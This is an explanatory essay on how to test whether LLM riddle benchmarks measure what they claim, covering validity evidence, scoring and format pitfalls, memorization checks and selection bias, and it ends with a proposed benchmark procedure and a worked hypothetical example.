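| Kind of evidence | What it should show | Example from the samurai riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items require the ability and cover its main forms | The obvious reading gives a wrong answer |
| Response process | Solvers reach their answers in the intended way | The solver splits 侍 instead of remembering the answer |
| Relation to other measures | Scores agree more with tests of similar abilities than with tests of different ones | Models that solve it also do well on other Japanese wordplay |
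| Freedom from irrelevant difficulty | Nothing unrelated to the ability causes failures | A full stop after "temple" doesn't cost the mark |

Researchers often neglect the response process, which is how a model arrives at its answer. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), a paper on models that classify texts for researchers, warns that agreement with human answers does not by itself establish validity. Sonar, for example, answered the car wash question correctly but based its answer on the pollution from producing food.

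### Items called riddles

A benchmark's name is poor evidence of its content. In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from mock examinations for Indian government jobs. About 60% involve putting things in order, 25% seating arrangements, 8% family relationships and 7% codes.

One puzzle describes six relatives from three generations and asks who is not in the second generation. Radhey is Krishna's son-in-law, Kanha is Hari's grandmother, and a few more clues place the others. The answer is Krishna, who must be Hari's grandfather. The solver can work this out step by step without reinterpreting the question.

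These are deduction puzzles, not insight problems, and Halder and colleagues describe them in much the same way. The plain reading is correct, so a model that looked for a double meaning would probably do worse. OpenAI's o3 solved 63.4% of the puzzles, but its failures don't show whether it takes riddles literally.

Some of the failures may not show weak deduction either, because the researchers limited thinking to 8,192 tokens. On the seating puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.7%, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.0%. One likely explanation is that R1 often used up its tokens before finishing. Another reasoning model, QwQ 32B, hit the limit in 55% of trials when it only had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

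The 23,777 puzzles in *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles for one another and mark the correct solution. Only 22.6% are tagged "riddle". Others are ciphers, logic puzzles or mathematics, so the overall score combines several abilities.

In the main results, which cover 255 of the puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% overall and 84.3% of those tagged as riddles. These results are much newer than NazoNazo's and show that a current model can solve most riddles of this kind. But as in NazoNazo, the model is told in the prompt what it is solving, so the score doesn't measure whether it can recognize a riddle without being told.

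One of the researchers estimates that about 80% of the tags are accurate, so they are a rough guide. A designer who wants only insight problems could ask two people to answer each item as plainly as possible. If the plain answer is correct, the item belongs in another category. This check would have caught the five "genuine" riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' set that have literal answers.

### Difficulty from wording, format and scoring

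A model's score can depend heavily on details of the prompt that should not matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed formatting such as spacing and separators in few-shot prompts, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 points.

That model is long out of date, but newer models still have the problem. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that small changes in prompt form, syntax or the order of answer options can systematically change models' answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics.

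The paper attributes the drop in accuracy on reworded questions to familiarity with the original wording. But rewording can also make a question less clear. To check, researchers could give one version or the other to people who have seen neither. If both groups do equally well, the new wording is probably not harder in itself.

The required answer format can also distort a score. Sharma and colleagues told models to end with a line beginning "ANSWER:". Grok 4.7 did so on its first reply for only 94 of the 235 puzzles it completed. The researchers asked again whenever the line was missing, and Grok then gave an answer every time. It scored 51.1%. If they had marked every first reply without the line as wrong, it could not have scored above 40%.

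Matching answers word for word would have distorted the scores even more. One riddle asks what is the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space. The listed answer is "letter E", so the matching program rejected GPT-6.1 Sol's answer, "E". Across the nine models, exact matching found only 45% to 60% of the answers that Sharma and colleagues finally counted as correct, and a language model judged the rest.

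Three judges agreed on 95% to 97% of these decisions, and no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points between judges. But all three saw the same listed answer, so any error in it would affect all three. For example, one riddle that none of the nine models solved asks what is "gone before you know it" but goes on and on. The listed answer is "Pi/pie". GPT-6.1 Sol answered "time", which someone who had not seen the listed answer might well accept.

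Leaving out failed runs can inflate a slow model's score, because models tend to time out on the puzzles that are hardest for them. When Sharma and colleagues reran puzzles on which Grok had exceeded the time limit, its score fell from 55.0% to 50.6%.

### Comparing scores with other tests

If two benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) requires this of two independently built tests of the same ability. Their scores should also agree more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities.

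Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both conditions in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, they measured how similarly the two ranked the models. Rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those from other reasoning tests. The scores therefore gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

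In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing an intended ability. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched exactly and free answers judged by a model. Two riddle benchmarks might therefore agree partly because both use a model as judge.

Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what their designers intended. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model can get this wrong through prejudice or careless reasoning, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

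The clearest success came from pairing benchmarks that test for opposite errors. Refusal benchmarks test whether models reject harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether they also reject harmless ones. Models that did better on the first tended to do worse on the second, which no one could have seen from refusal scores alone. Riddles can be paired in a similar way with versions that have the trick removed.

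Test results can also agree because some models are better at almost everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often measure little more than a model's size.

A *partial correlation* estimates how much agreement remains after allowing for a third measure. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between two riddle benchmarks, and let *r*₁g and *r*₂g be their correlations with a general ability score. Then:

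partial correlation = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁g × *r*₂g) / √[(1 − *r*₁g²)(1 − *r*₂g²)]

If the two riddle benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability, their partial correlation after controlling for general ability is (0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²), or about 0.28. General ability would then account for most of the agreement between them.

Checks like these need many models and, ideally, the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish such results as standard practice. Sharma and colleagues have done so for *PUZZLING-BENCH*, so others can rescore the answers or remove faulty puzzles.

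### Taking information away

A *partial-input test* removes something that the solver should need. If the model still answers correctly, it has found another route to the answer. Sharma and colleagues did this with 100 puzzles that include images:

| Model | With the image | Without the image | Loss on puzzles completed both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 23.5 points |
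| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.5% | 28.1% | 34.8 points |

The images clearly helped, but each model solved nearly a third of the puzzles without them. The models may have memorized some answers, but neither did worse without images on the 20 newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier. This suggests that the text of some puzzles was enough to solve them. A designer testing how models use images should replace those puzzles.

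One way to check a multiple-choice riddle benchmark is to show the model only the answer options. With four options, guessing gives 25%. A model that scores 45% without seeing the questions must be using clues in the options or remembering the test. It may still use the questions when it can see them, so the designer can't correct its normal score by subtracting the extra 20 points. But the designer can remove the items that several models answer correctly from the options alone and check whether the results change.

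If a riddle has no answer options, testers can remove its decisive clue. For example, if the samurai riddle no longer says that the samurai ran away, a model that still answers "temple" has probably memorized the riddle.

Removing hints from puzzles in *PUZZLING-BENCH* probably tested how well models find solutions, not whether they recognise puzzles, because the prompt identified every item as a puzzle with or without hints. Of the 255 puzzles in the main set, 40 came with hints from the person who had posted them. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 38 of these both ways, solving 21 with hints and 17 without. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 40 both ways, solving 20 with hints and 14 without. Most of the loss came from puzzles with at least two hints.

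The sample is small for such a conclusion. On puzzles without hints, where the two prompts were identical, 9 to 13 answers per model changed from right to wrong between runs, and 9 to 13 changed from wrong to right. At that rate, about two of the 38 or 40 hinted puzzles would change in each direction by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's net loss of four puzzles could be partly due to chance, but Opus's loss of six is harder to explain that way.

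Comparing scores on old and new puzzles is another way to check whether models remember the answers. All nine models scored 6 to 24 points lower on 56 puzzles posted from May 2026 onwards than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. They may have remembered some of the older puzzles, but the recent ones may also be harder. Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, even though its training data extends into June 2026 and could include some of the new puzzles. Sharma and colleagues rightly treat the comparison as a warning sign of memorization, not a measurement of it.

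### Questions chosen because a model failed them

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions reliably. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), each family has an original question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout.

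The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every version in a family correctly across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. Some loss is inevitable under the stricter rule. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row right 61%. If each version gets four tries, the models' errors must therefore cluster in certain families.

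A riddle benchmark should report results from repeating the same question separately from results on changed versions of it. If a model gives different answers to an identical question, chance affects its answers. If it always solves one version and always fails another, some difference between the versions matters, and only this pattern points to a particular wording that the model misreads.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple and relatable, and it had to be surprising for a strong model to fail it. Because of this selection, the benchmark can show that models still fail some very easy questions, but not how often they fail easy questions in general.

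Selecting questions that a model got wrong also makes the model look worse on them than it is. For example, a model might make a random slip on 2% of its answers, whatever the question. If it answers 10,000 questions four times each, it will get about 776 of them wrong at least once. If the designer keeps only those questions, the model's score on them in the original tries will be about 74%. On a retest it will score about 98% without having improved, because its slips were random and these questions are no harder for it than the others.

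Keeping only the questions that a strong model fails raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model fails those 10 and 40 others. Faulty questions make up 1% of the candidates but 20% of the selected questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert questions, has the same risk because it excluded questions that leading models could answer.

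A benchmark built by selecting riddles that models get wrong would contain unusually many obscure riddles, bad puns and incomplete answer keys. It would be useful for studying how models fail, but its score would not show how often they misread riddles. To measure that, the designer should choose riddles without looking at any model's answers, or at least include an unfiltered random sample.

### A procedure for a riddle benchmark

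The checks above suggest a way to build a test that can tell literal reading from other causes of failure.

1. State the ability in one sentence. "Notices that a question is a riddle without being told" and "solves a riddle after being told" are separate abilities and need separate scores.

2. Give every item with and without a label, in separate conversations. The wording "This question may be a riddle" can go before items that are not riddles without misleading the model. Because this label is weaker than a definite statement, the model may still take some labelled riddles literally, and the simple formula for the recognition rate won't be exact.

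3. Include non-riddles. Each riddle should have a trick-removed version, and there should also be some ordinary questions that don't resemble riddles at all.

4. In another conversation, show the model each item and ask whether it is a riddle or an ordinary question. Asking this before the model answers the item would turn the question into a hint.

5. Vary the wording and the answer format. At least one format should let the model write out its working before it gives a final answer, and people should check that the rewording hasn't changed the solution.

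6. Have people score the answers by meaning without knowing which model wrote them or whether the prompt had a label. They have to see the question, so they will know which version it was. They should also record whether each wrong answer rests on a literal reading or a failed trick.

7. Before collecting any answers, write down which result will count as misreading. Otherwise it is easy to find a rule afterwards that fits whatever happened.

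In the last step, the designer could conclude that literal reading is a major cause of failure if the label raises accuracy on riddles by at least 10 points, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.05, and most of the newly correct answers replace literal ones. Accuracy on trick-removed riddles must also fall by no more than 5 points, since a larger fall would suggest that the label makes the model answer as if every question had a trick. These limits are a matter of judgement and should suit the purpose of the test.

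### Matching results to explanations

No single score identifies the cause of failure, but combinations of results can narrow it down.

| Pattern of results | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The label turns many literal answers into correct ones and does little harm on trick-removed riddles | The model had been reading riddles literally |
| The label changes little, and most wrong answers are failed tricks | The model recognises riddles but can't solve them |
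| Literal answers remain common even with the label | The model ignores the label or can't find any second reading |
| The model identifies riddles when asked but answers them literally | It can tell riddles apart but doesn't do so unprompted |
| The model invents tricks in many trick-removed riddles | It expects a trick whenever a question resembles a riddle |
| Accuracy falls sharply on reworded or new riddles | The model remembered the originals, or the new items are harder |
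| Accuracy rises when people score by meaning | The answer format or the answer key caused some of the failures |

More than one row can apply to the same model. If the label has little effect, comparing unsolved and solved example riddles can help show what the model is missing.

Take an invented test of two models on 200 new riddles and a trick-removed version of each. People scored the answers by meaning.

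| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Riddles solved without the label | 100 | 100 |
| Riddles solved with the label | 140 | 104 |
| Wrong answers without the label: literal | 60 | 9 |
| Wrong answers without the label: failed trick | 35 | 86 |
| Wrong answers without the label: unclear | 5 | 5 |
| Trick-removed riddles correct without the label | 184 | 118 |
| Trick-removed riddles correct with the label | 176 | 90 |
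| Riddles identified as riddles when asked | 172 | 190 |
| Trick-removed riddles wrongly identified as riddles | 26 | 131 |

A test made up only of unlabelled riddles would give both models 50%, yet they fail for different reasons.

For Model A, the label turned 48 wrong answers into right ones and 8 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 20 points, a change that would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001). Of the 48 newly correct answers, 42 replaced literal ones. Accuracy on riddles with the trick removed fell by only 4 points, so the result meets all the rule's conditions.

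Literal reading still doesn't explain all of Model A's failures. Of its 100 failures without the label, 35 came from the wrong trick and 60 were literal answers. The model still failed 18 of those 60 riddles with the label, so literal reading seems to have been the only obstacle in the other 42. The true number may be nearer 34, because 8 riddles went from solved to unsolved when the label was added, which suggests that a similar number of the improvements were luck.

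When asked directly, Model A failed to recognize only 28 riddles as riddles, so it could recognize at least 32 of the 60 that it read literally. Making the model check what kind of question it has before it answers might fix its answers to these.

For Model B, the label produced 14 gains and 10 losses, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Nearly all its wrong answers to riddles were failed attempts at a trick answer. It got 82 of the trick-removed riddles wrong without the label and 110 wrong with it, and it called about two-thirds of the trick-removed riddles riddles. Its signal-detection sensitivity is about 1.2, compared with 2.2 for Model A. Telling Model B that a question may be a riddle would worsen its main problem, which is seeing tricks where there are none.

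Scoring could have hidden part of this. Suppose automatic matching had rejected 10 of Model A's correct unlabelled answers because they were full sentences, but only 2 of Model B's. Model A would have appeared weaker, with 90 riddles solved against 98, although both had solved 100.
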